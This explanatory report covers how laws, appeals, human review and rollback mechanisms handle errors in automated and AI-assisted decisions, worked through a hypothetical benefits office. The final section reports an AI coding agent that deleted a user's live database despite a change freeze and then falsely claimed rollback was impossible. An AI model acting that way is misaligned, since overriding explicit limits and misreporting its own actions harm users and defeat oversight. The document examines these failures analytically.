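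OMB memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) sets minimum practices for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects. It gave agencies a year to introduce testing, monitoring and human oversight. Where appropriate, agencies must also give people affected by a decision access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum does not bind companies or state benefit offices.

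California's privacy regulations cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. From January 2027, these businesses must explain the technology's logic on request and usually let people opt out. They don't have to offer an opt-out if they let people appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision.

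California also passed a law on discipline and dismissal in September 2026. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a human corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer cannot corroborate.

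The law is narrower than the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025 as "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that lawmakers also removed a worker's right to sue for damages. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the final version, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

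Colorado sets more detailed requirements for the reviewer than the other regimes do. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision and have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The deployer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which gives it some scope to refuse.

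### What applies now and what may change

The EU postponed the main duties of the AI Act before they took effect. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The logging, retention and oversight duties do not apply until then.

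The start date for the right to an explanation in Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from those duties, so an applicant might argue that her right began in August 2026. But the right depends on the act's definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed part, so December 2027 is the safer date to plan for.

Systems already in use by then have a further grace period. Under the act as it stood in 2024, this period ended if the system's design changed significantly, and public authorities had to comply by August 2030 even if it hadn't. An office that launched its system in 2027 might therefore claim nearly three more years, but someone would have to decide whether rewriting a prompt counted as a significant design change.

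GDPR article 22 may change as well. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban on fully automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving away from that approach, but a draft compromise among the member states appears to have dropped the change, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The negotiations are separate from those on the AI Act, and Freshfields expected an agreement in the first half of 2027. Until then the current article applies.

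Colorado's act is due to start on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is already suspended because of xAI's challenge to the state's earlier AI law. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page mentions no suspension and still gives the January date. The Attorney General has scheduled a hearing on the draft regulations for 26 October 2026, so the details of the notice and the review could still change.

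| Rule | Who is bound | What they must keep, and for how long | Who may see it | Remedy for the person affected | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Logs for six months; providers' documentation for ten years; no mention of prompts | Regulators; the person gets an explanation | Explanation; complaint to a regulator | 2 December 2027 |
| EU GDPR | Organisations that process personal data | Evidence of compliance; no fixed period for logs | The person gets her data and the logic; an authority or court can examine trade secrets | Human intervention and challenge, if article 22 applies; complaint or lawsuit | 2018 |
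| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Organisations that make significant automated decisions | No period for prompts or logs in the rules on automated decisions | The person gets information about the decision | Human intervention and challenge | February 2026 |
| OMB M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Tests and impact assessments; no period for prompts | Mainly the agency and its overseers | Human review and appeal, where appropriate | April 2026 |
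| OMB M-26-04 | US federal agencies, and vendors through contracts | Vendor documents, which may include a system prompt | The agency | None | December 2025 |
| California privacy regulations | Larger businesses | Records of people's requests for two years | The person gets an explanation of the logic | Opt-out or human appeal | 1 January 2027 |
| California employment regulation | Employers | System data for four years, possibly including prompts | State investigators and courts | Discrimination claim | October 2025 |
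| California SB 947 | Employers that discipline or dismiss staff | The digest of the law gives no period for prompts | The worker gets a description of her own data | Employer may not use an output it cannot corroborate | 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Compliance records for three years; changelogs required of developers, optional for deployers | The person can request the version number and data sources | Correction of data; human review | 1 January 2027, unless delayed |
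| FINRA guidance | US brokerage firms | Suggests prompt and output logs, with model versions | The firm and its examiners | None of its own | December 2025 |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Records of decisions; the assessment asks about versions and changes | The public sees the assessment; the person gets an explanation | Existing appeals | 2020 |

### The benefits office under EU and Colorado law

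Suppose the office is in an EU country and refuses the driver in March 2028, when the AI Act's main duties apply to its system. She requests her data under the GDPR and an explanation under article 86 of the AI Act. The office replies that the model recommended refusal because her income of 3,000 euros exceeded the limit of 1,500. She can now see the mistake and send her accounts to the ordinary benefits tribunal, which can correct the decision.

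Timing matters more if she wants to know why it happened. If she complains to a regulator within six months, the office must still have its logs, and the regulator can compare them with the documented design. After eight months, the office may have lawfully deleted them. The GDPR also favours deletion, because organisations may not keep personal data longer than they need it. An office can justify keeping logs longer by matching the retention period to the deadline for appeals, and it would be wise to do this before the first dispute.

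Suppose the same office is in Denver. The act lists public benefits, but it defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado", which may not cover a government office. If it does, the model's recommendation clearly brings the refusal under the act, even though a caseworker confirmed it. The driver would then receive a notice within 30 days and could ask for the system's version number.

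The applicant's right to correct inaccurate data would not help her, because her takings are accurate on the form and the error lies in how the system treated them. She needs the human review, where a trained person has to consider her accounts. The reviewer should find the mistake if they know the rule on self-employed applicants, but could still repeat it if their only guide to the rules were the shortened prompt.

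If the office refused to review the case, the driver could not sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the office 60 days to correct the violation. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). But the legislature gave the state's law department just $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post, so the department will probably concentrate on large patterns of complaints and not pursue most individual refusals.

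Neither regime clearly requires the office to look for other applicants affected by the shortened prompt. Under the AI Act, a provider must correct a system that breaks the rules, but this duty does not extend to refusals the system has already produced. In Colorado, an applicant must request a review. An applicant who never suspects an error therefore does not benefit from the driver's success unless the office decides to reopen similar cases.

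### When a caseworker signs the decision

The caseworker's confirmation of the refusal makes little difference in Denver, but in the EU the driver could lose her rights under article 22 because of it, since that article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Lawyers disagree about how much human involvement takes a decision outside the article.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice interpreted "automated decision" broadly in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores for lenders and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that people would otherwise be left with less protection, because the agency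 could deny making a decision and the lender could not explain the score.

The driver could argue that the model's recommendation plays the same role as SCHUFA's score. The office would answer that it has no such gap, since one organisation runs the model, employs the caseworkers and can explain the whole process. It could add that the word "solely" must have some effect, and that a caseworker with the power to disagree plays a real part in the decision.

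Under official EU guidance from 2018, token human involvement is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. In 2023, a Dutch appeal court similarly found that human involvement in Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. The test in UK law is now explicitly whether the human involvement was "meaningful". Under these tests, the caseworker's formal power to disagree would not be enough for the office to win.

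How a caseworker uses the power is a question of fact. If caseworkers confirm 98 per cent of recommended refusals, they may be deferring to the model, or the model may usually be right. Working time is better evidence. At 20 minutes a file, 300 applications a day take 100 hours, or about 14 caseworkers working seven hours each. If the office employs only four, they have less than six minutes per file and cannot be examining every applicant's accounts. The office could also insert test files with recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the caseworkers catch. Asking caseworkers whether they used their own judgement would provide only weak evidence, since the analysts in Anthropic's experiment often presented the agent's arguments as their own.

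An essay in Psyche argues that adding human review tends to produce more mistakes, even when the underlying tool is simple. This is a reason to test reviewers as carefully as models, and it weakens the case for sending every decision to a human. It applies less to an appeal like the driver's, in which the reviewer gets accounts and arguments that the model did not use or never had.

Colorado's legislature avoided the word "solely", so its law also covers systems that materially influence a decision without making it alone. A system does this if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by recommending or ranking. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that the draft regulations are broader than the GDPR and California's privacy rules and could cover many ordinary business activities. But this breadth stops an office from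 avoiding its duties by having a person sign off on the system's output.

But the act excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. The benefits office could stop asking its model for a recommendation and ask for a one-page summary of each file instead. If the prompt did not tell the model to include business expenses, the caseworker might read only that the driver earns 3,000 euros a month, and refuse her. The office could then claim that the act did not apply, even though the wording of its prompt had again determined the outcome.

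## What happens when people appeal automated decisions

Even where the law gives the taxi driver a right to a review, she has to ask for it. The best public data on how many people ask for a review come from US health insurance, where insurers report both refusals and appeals. The figures combine refusals that involved software with those that did not, so they don't show how often people appeal AI decisions in particular.

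### Appeals against US health insurers

People who buy insurance through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, almost never appeal when an insurer refuses a claim. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers there refused about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals, or about one in 320.

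KFF calculates that insurers upheld 66 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. The 165,863 upheld refusals it counts are only 63 per cent of the known appeals, perhaps because the regulator withholds very small numbers. With either percentage, appeals overturned about one in 900 of all refusals. Some other refusals were corrected without an appeal, for example when a doctor sent in a new claim with the missing details.

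Customers who lose an appeal can sometimes go to an independent reviewer, and about 4 per cent did. Many don't know that they can. In a 2023 survey by KFF, only 40 per cent of insured adults believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people on Medicare, the federal programme for people over 65 or disabled. These insurers often require approval before a treatment, known as prior authorisation. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reported that they refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

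The last column of the table multiplies the share appealed by the share won.

| Programme | Refusals | Appealed | Appeals won, at least in part | Refusals corrected on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov claims, 2024 | 85 million | 0.3% | 34–37% | 0.1% |
| Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Traditional Medicare prior authorisation, 2022 | 72,029 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

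Newer figures cover 2025, the first year for which insurers had to post their prior-authorisation results. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of standard requests and marketplace insurers 18 per cent. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* reports that appeals overturned 67 per cent of contested decisions in Medicare Advantage and 43 per cent in the marketplace. The Medicare Advantage figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 80.7 per cent because it comes from a different set of data that covers only the largest insurers.

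### Why successful appeals do not measure errors

People who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so the Medicare Advantage figures do not show that four in five of all refusals were wrong. People are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, a persistent doctor or a lot of money at stake, and less likely if they are very ill or trust the refusal letter.

Suppose the benefits office refuses 10,000 applicants. If 1 per cent of them appeal and 80 per cent of those appeals succeed, the office corrects 80 refusals, or 0.8 per cent. That figure stays the same whether the other 9,900 refusals contain no errors or thousands. In general, if a is the share of refusals appealed, s the success rate and u the error rate among refusals that nobody appealed, the share of all refusals that were wrong is

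a × s + (1 − a) × u.

This calculation treats every successful appeal as an error and every failed one as a correct refusal. With a at 1 per cent and s at 80 per cent, the total can range from 0.8 per cent, if u is zero, to 99.8 per cent, if every unappealed refusal was wrong. The same calculation for Medicare Advantage gives a range from 9 to 98 per cent.

The office can narrow the range only by measuring u. It could pick 400 refusals at random from the 9,900 and have caseworkers decide them again from the original papers, without seeing the model's recommendation. If they find 40 errors, u is about 10 per cent, give or take 3 points. In that case, about 990 errors would remain uncorrected, and appeals would have caught only 80 of roughly 1,070.

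The outcome of an appeal does not always show whether the first decision was right. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the first request lacked a required document. In that case, the refusal may have been correct given the documents the insurer had. An appeal can also fail because the reviewer repeats the original mistake.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

Since January 2026, Medicare has tested AI in prior authorisation. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, had required advance approval for only a few services. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model extended the requirement to 13 more, including steroid injections for back pain, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired one technology company for each state to review the requests.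 A doctor can instead treat the patient first, and the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March for records about the programme. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more in late October. Most of what the public knows about the companies' work comes from these records, which mainly cover the first three months.

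In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, Hanson describes letters from the October batch in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. In Arizona, Zyter had sent no decision letters by the time CMS found out. CMS wrote to Virtix Health, the company in Washington state, about "denial patterns that raise questions", incomplete letters, and blank letters, which give patients nothing to contest.

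Genzeon took responsibility and replied that it had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. The release contains no written replies from Virtix or from Innovaccer, the Ohio company, whose online portal had missed two deadlines.

The companies also treated similar requests very differently. Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. Innovaccer told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A patient in Ohio could therefore have received approval for an injection that a patient in Washington was refused, even if their health and Medicare's rules were the same.

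### How the companies earn their money

CMS pays each company a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* put the share at up to 20 per cent. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, put it at up to 25 per cent. It also quoted a warning from CMS's actuary that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

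Two rules are meant to counter this incentive. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and poor scores for speed and accuracy reduce its payments. However, EFF found in CMS's reporting guide that low scores cut payments by only 5 to 10 per cent.

An example shows how weak these rules could be. Suppose a company refuses 1,000 requests for a $1,000 treatment and earns 20 per cent of the savings, or $200,000. If appeals overturned refusals as rarely as they did in traditional Medicare in 2022, about 18 patients would win their appeals and the company would lose $3,600. The maximum deduction for poor quality would take about another $19,600. The company would keep roughly $177,000, even if most of the refusals were wrong.

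The 2022 rate covers other services, and CMS has not published a rate for WISeR. The company would also lose its share if a doctor resubmitted a refused request and Medicare eventually paid, but would keep it if the doctor or patient gave up. The payment rules therefore reward the companies for refusals that nobody challenges, although the records don't show that any reviewer refused a request for this reason.

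### The agency's account, and what is still unknown

CMS maintains that licensed clinicians decide every recommendation not to pay, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. CMS also says that the programme leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergency care. The agency had reason to worry about spending. Medicare's bill for skin substitutes, which doctors use on chronic wounds, rose by nearly 700 per cent in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. Abe Sutton, who runs the programme, told reporters that it aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care".

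The letters support part of the agency's case because they show that CMS found faults within weeks and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. As Hanson points out, they do not establish that any patient lost necessary care. There is better evidence of delay from a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where procedures that used to take about two weeks in total needed four to eight weeks just for approval.

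The programme has also reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0 per cent relative to their earlier level and the other services by 19.5 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the care patients no longer received had been wasteful or necessary. Some doctors may have stopped offering the treatments, and counts of refusals and appeals leave out patients whose doctors never send a request.

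EFF says it is unclear what data the companies' AI systems were trained on or whether the systems have safeguards against wrongful refusals. EFF asked CMS for tests of accuracy and bias, but its list of the released records includes none. Nobody has published how often the software recommends a refusal, how often a clinician disagrees, or how long the clinician spends on the file. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether clinicians make the decisions themselves or approve the software's.

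In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, ruled that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. The ruling was about procedure and did not address whether the AI worked. A month later, 31 House Democrats asked CMS for more data, including the most common reasons for dismissing requests, according to Healthcare Dive.

### When human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

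CMS relies on clinicians to catch wrong recommendations. Research on other systems shows that reviewers sometimes do this well.

Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault gave some families wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nothing on the screen marked it as wrong. Staff also had the caller's account and the county's records, so they could form their own view. A caseworker who sees only a model's summary of an application has no other source to check it against.

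An override can correct an error or introduce one, so the override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied US judges who could override an algorithm's advice on bail. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and a reviewer overrides 60 of its decisions, a rate of 6 per cent. If 40 of those overrides correct an error and 20 introduce one, 80 errors remain. If 20 correct an error and 40 introduce one, the total rises to 120.

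In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and used evidence of this kind to argue that most people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He added that such policies can make matters worse by giving agencies an excuse to adopt faulty systems and letting them blame the reviewer for the results. He proposed instead that an agency first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

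A large test from 2025 supports Green's first claim. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Better training in how the AI works would not have changed that priority. The analysts in Anthropic's 2026 experiment on judgement calls also mostly adopted the option their AI agent favoured, although neither option was wrong.

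Other results make it hard to conclude that humans should be removed from the decision. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment in each case. Seeing the assessment did not measurably improve the judge's decisions on cash bail, but the assessment alone and a large language model alone both did worse than the judge.

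Some scholars accept much of Green's evidence but want to repair oversight. Johann Laux argued in 2023 that institutions should assume overseers may be incompetent or biased, and set up checks on them. Sterz and colleagues (2024) list what an overseer needs, including the power to intervene, enough understanding of the case and suitable motives. These proposals are closer to Green's than they look, since he does not object to human review that an agency has tested and found to work. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, EFF similarly argued about WISeR in October that a human in the loop is "probably not enough" without the time and authority to disagree.

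### Three mass corrections

When one faulty rule affects thousands of people, correcting refusals one appeal at a time takes too long. Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands have each had to correct such decisions in bulk, though none of their systems used prompts or language models.

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. It compared claimants' records with employers' and sent questions about any mismatch, often to online accounts that people no longer checked. If nobody replied, it could record fraud and demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and reversed 85 per cent of them. It also reversed 44 per cent of 22,589 findings in which staff had taken part. The two groups contained different cases, so the difference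 in reversal rates does not measure the effect of staff involvement, but thousands of errors remained even when staff took part.

Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no income. The scheme counted her as earning A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits, and produced a debt. She then had to find old payslips to disprove it. The hypothetical benefits office is required by its rule to average income over a year, whereas benefits under Australian law depended on what people had earned in each fortnight.

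In the Netherlands, the tax authority accused parents of childcare-benefit fraud and often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small mistake or a missing payment. A risk model helped select parents for checks, and for some years it counted not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials made the decisions. The harsh all-or-nothing rule came from the authority's reading of the law, so replacing the model alone would have left the rule in force.

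| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People wronged | About 40,000 | About 433,000 | About 40,000 parents recognised by 2025 |
| Main period | 2013–2015 | 2015–2019 | 2005–2019 |
| Repayment and compensation | About $21 million in refunds by 2017; a $20 million settlement agreed in 2022 | About A$751 million in refunds from 2020; A$112 million in a first settlement; another A$475 million agreed in 2025 | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent, or about €1.2 billion in all |
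| Time from the end of the practice to the latest step | More than eight years, to final court approval in 2024 | Nearly six years | Still under way after more than five years |
| Losses that money could not restore | Bankruptcies, damaged credit records | Deaths by suicide, years of distress | Lost homes and jobs, broken families |

Some of these losses are hard to attribute. Well over a thousand children of affected Dutch parents went into care, but Statistics Netherlands compared these families with similar ones and found no sign that the affair had made this more likely. That finding is about averages, so it does not rule out an effect in a particular family. In Australia, a royal commission heard from relatives of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

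### What carries over to decisions made with prompts

People could appeal in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, but the appeals did not stop the errors. Many people in Michigan did not know that the agency had accused them until it took their wages or tax refunds. In Australia, the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his rulings or change its method. The tribunal did not publish the rulings, so other people could not cite them. The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so parents with a good case lost.

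Carney's rulings suggest that if the taxi driver wins, someone with authority over the prompt should have to find out whether the same fault affected others, and record the answer. Otherwise the benefits office may go on paying the few who appeal and refusing everyone else. The Dutch cases show that the success rate of appeals is not a reliable check, because a court or reviewer who shares the office's mistake will make a bad rule look sound.

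How an office finds the victims also matters. Australia could use its own records to identify debts based on averaging, and refund them without waiting for each person to complain. The Dutch government asked parents to come forward and had to assess each of the roughly 69,000 who did. It introduced the flat payment of €30,000 partly because calculating individual losses was slow. An office with good logs could likewise pay a fixed sum quickly and settle larger losses later.

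Faults in a prompt will often be harder to trace than Robodebt's. Averaging was a formula, so an investigator could recalculate any debt and get the same result. The shortened prompt may cause the model to make an error about one taxi driver but not about another with the same accounts. Any decision made with that prompt may therefore be wrong, and a caseworker has to decide all of those cases again.

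The office can also look for errors before anyone complains. Suppose it refuses 3,000 applicants a month, 68 of them wrongly because of the shortened prompt. If 1 per cent of those 68 appeal, the office should expect less than one appeal a month. If it rechecks 100 random refusals each month, it has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the 68. A caseworker who works through the accounts in that case can see that the applicant's expenses are missing from the calculation.

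## Undoing the actions of AI agents

Until now, the model at the benefits office has only made recommendations. Suppose the office no longer requires the caseworker to confirm each recommendation and lets an AI agent act on it. The agent marks the taxi driver's case as refused, stops a payment, writes her letter and notifies her landlord, all within a minute. Restoring the old prompt would reverse none of this, so the office would have to deal with each effect separately.

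### Three classes of action

The office can undo some actions exactly. If the agent changed the driver's status from "pending" to "refused" and the software saved the old value, an employee can restore it. For others, the office can only compensate her. It can refund money it wrongly collected, but she still had to manage without it for a while. It cannot undo some actions at all. It cannot make the landlord forget that she applied for benefits, and a court may reject an appeal an agent filed a day late.

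Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: the organisation must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever restores it must already have permission to do so, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. The last condition means that an action can become harder to undo over time. The driver's status is easy to restore on Monday morning, but by the afternoon she may have logged in, read it and cancelled her lease.

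Their full scale has five levels, adding one for actions with no effect, such as looking something up, and one for actions that are hard to recover from because another person or organisation has to help. They labelled 536 tools that agents can call and judged that 203 change something. Of these, they marked 115, or 57 per cent, as irreversible.

The labels are drafts that the researchers made with help from AI. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, again with AI suggestions, the new ratings matched the draft for 75 and were higher for 67. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. An office should therefore test whether it can undo an action in its own systems before relying on a tool's label.

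### How the mechanisms work

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented an early design for undoing agents' actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that will carry it out, so a system should let the agent act, show a human the result and offer an undo button. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, they proposed limiting the agent's access, for example by letting it read email but not send it.

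GoEX first looks up the reverse of an action in a table of known pairs. If the table has no entry, it uses a language model to write one and later records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong the first time. That is tolerable for a chat message but not for a large payment. They did not measure how often the reversals succeeded.

Later systems combine several mechanisms, each of which works for different effects.

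A snapshot is a copy of a file or database that the software saves before the agent changes it. If something goes wrong, the software restores the copy, which also erases anything other people have added since. When Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four text files, restoring the snapshot always erased any edits people had made after the agent's. A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. It removed only the agent's edit if the later edit was in another paragraph, and left the file unchanged if both edits had changed the same line. If the benefits office restored Monday's whole database on Wednesday, it would correct the driver's status but also erase about 600 other decisions.

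**Transactions.** A transaction groups several steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the idea to agents. The group becomes final only if it meets the conditions of the task. Otherwise, the system reverses or compensates for the agent's actions so far. The office could group the refusal with the order to stop the payment, so that a crash between the two would not leave a refused applicant on the payment list. Databases do this reliably for their own records, but they cannot include the landlord's inbox in a transaction. Keeping a transaction open for days could also make colleagues wait for the same records.

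**Compensating actions** undo steps that have already taken effect in other systems. The software runs an opposite action for each step, starting with the latest. Suppose the agent records a debt of 800 euros against the driver and then sets up a monthly deduction to collect it. The office has to cancel the deduction before it deletes the debt, or the payment system may keep collecting money for a debt that no longer exists. Database researchers described this method, called a saga, in 1987.

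A holding period keeps a message or payment inside the organisation until the whole task has passed its checks. *Cordon* (2026) holds external effects in this way and no longer treats them as ordinarily recoverable once it has released them.

One safeguard is to require a person's approval before the agent takes an irreversible step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether the organisation can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. It also warns that compensation becomes difficult when several agents work at once, because one agent may already have built on a step that another tries to reverse.

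### Tests of rollback

Few agent systems include a rollback mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found one in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

SagaLLM (2025) was among the first to apply sagas to language models. According to *POLAR* (2026), it works out the compensating actions while it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), moves compensation out of the model's plan and into software that logs every tool call. After a failure, the software retries the call, then looks for an alternative, and finally works backwards through the log, cancelling each step. A developer can list pairs of actions and their compensations in advance, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight", or leave a language model to find them.

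On simulated customer-service tasks, RAC succeeded in 97 per cent of airline runs, 100 per cent of retail runs and 99 per cent of telecoms runs, compared with 82, 90 and 45 per cent for an ordinary agent. A run also counted as a success if the agent handed the customer to a human without leaving anything half done, so the success rates are higher than the completion rates. According to the researchers' logs, RAC completed 81 per cent of the airline tasks. Its extra reliability also required more tokens and time. In telecoms, RAC used 176,000 tokens and took 58 seconds per task, compared with 49,000 tokens and 16 seconds for the ordinary agent.

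In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking was rigged to fail, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. RAC did so in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with the more advanced GPT-5.4. Three runs per model are too few to compare the models, but they show that a system with a good average can fail at the task it was built for.

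A system can also undo far more than it needs to. In one test without a spending limit, SagaLLM kept revising its plan and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it gave up. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so the original system might have done better.

*Atomix*, by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), treats each kind of effect differently. When an agent books a trip, Atomix makes the hotel and flight reservations immediately, because it can cancel them. It holds the confirmation email and tells the agent that the email is queued. Before sending it, Atomix checks that all earlier work on the same records has finished. If the trip falls through, Atomix cancels the reservations and discards the email.

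The researchers tested whether messages got out when a task had failed. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes of failure, such as a timeout or out-of-date information.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the message in the wrong class | 300 |

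For each cause, a method stopped either all the messages or none, so "400" means that compensation failed for four of the five causes. The figures do not estimate everyday failure rates. Atomix also delivered all 500 messages that should have gone out. Two older methods did equally well once the researchers had written special code for the email tool, about 50 lines for one and 30 for the other, compared with 17 for Atomix.

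The last row matters most to an office. If an engineer labels an irreversible message as reversible, the software sends it immediately. RAC carries a similar risk because it treats any tool without a known compensating action as having no side effects. During a rollback, it would skip the notice to the landlord and could still report that the rollback was complete. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier is safer because it treats unknown actions as irreversible.

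Atomix completed 17 of 30 customer-service tasks without leaving errors behind when 30 per cent of tool calls were made to fail. Restoring a saved state completed 16, and compensation alone completed 2. The difference between 17 and 16 is too small to show which of those two methods is better. Atomix completed 6 of 10 tasks when no failures were injected, so the model itself probably caused many of the remaining failures. The checks added about 7 millionths of a second to each step, so computing time is no reason to leave them out, though someone still has to classify every tool correctly.

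Even Atomix cannot make two irreversible messages depend on each other. If it releases the driver's letter and the landlord's notice together and the notice fails, the letter has already been sent.

### Two deleted databases

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent 12 days in July 2025 building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. It then told him, according to his posts quoted in LatestLY, that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

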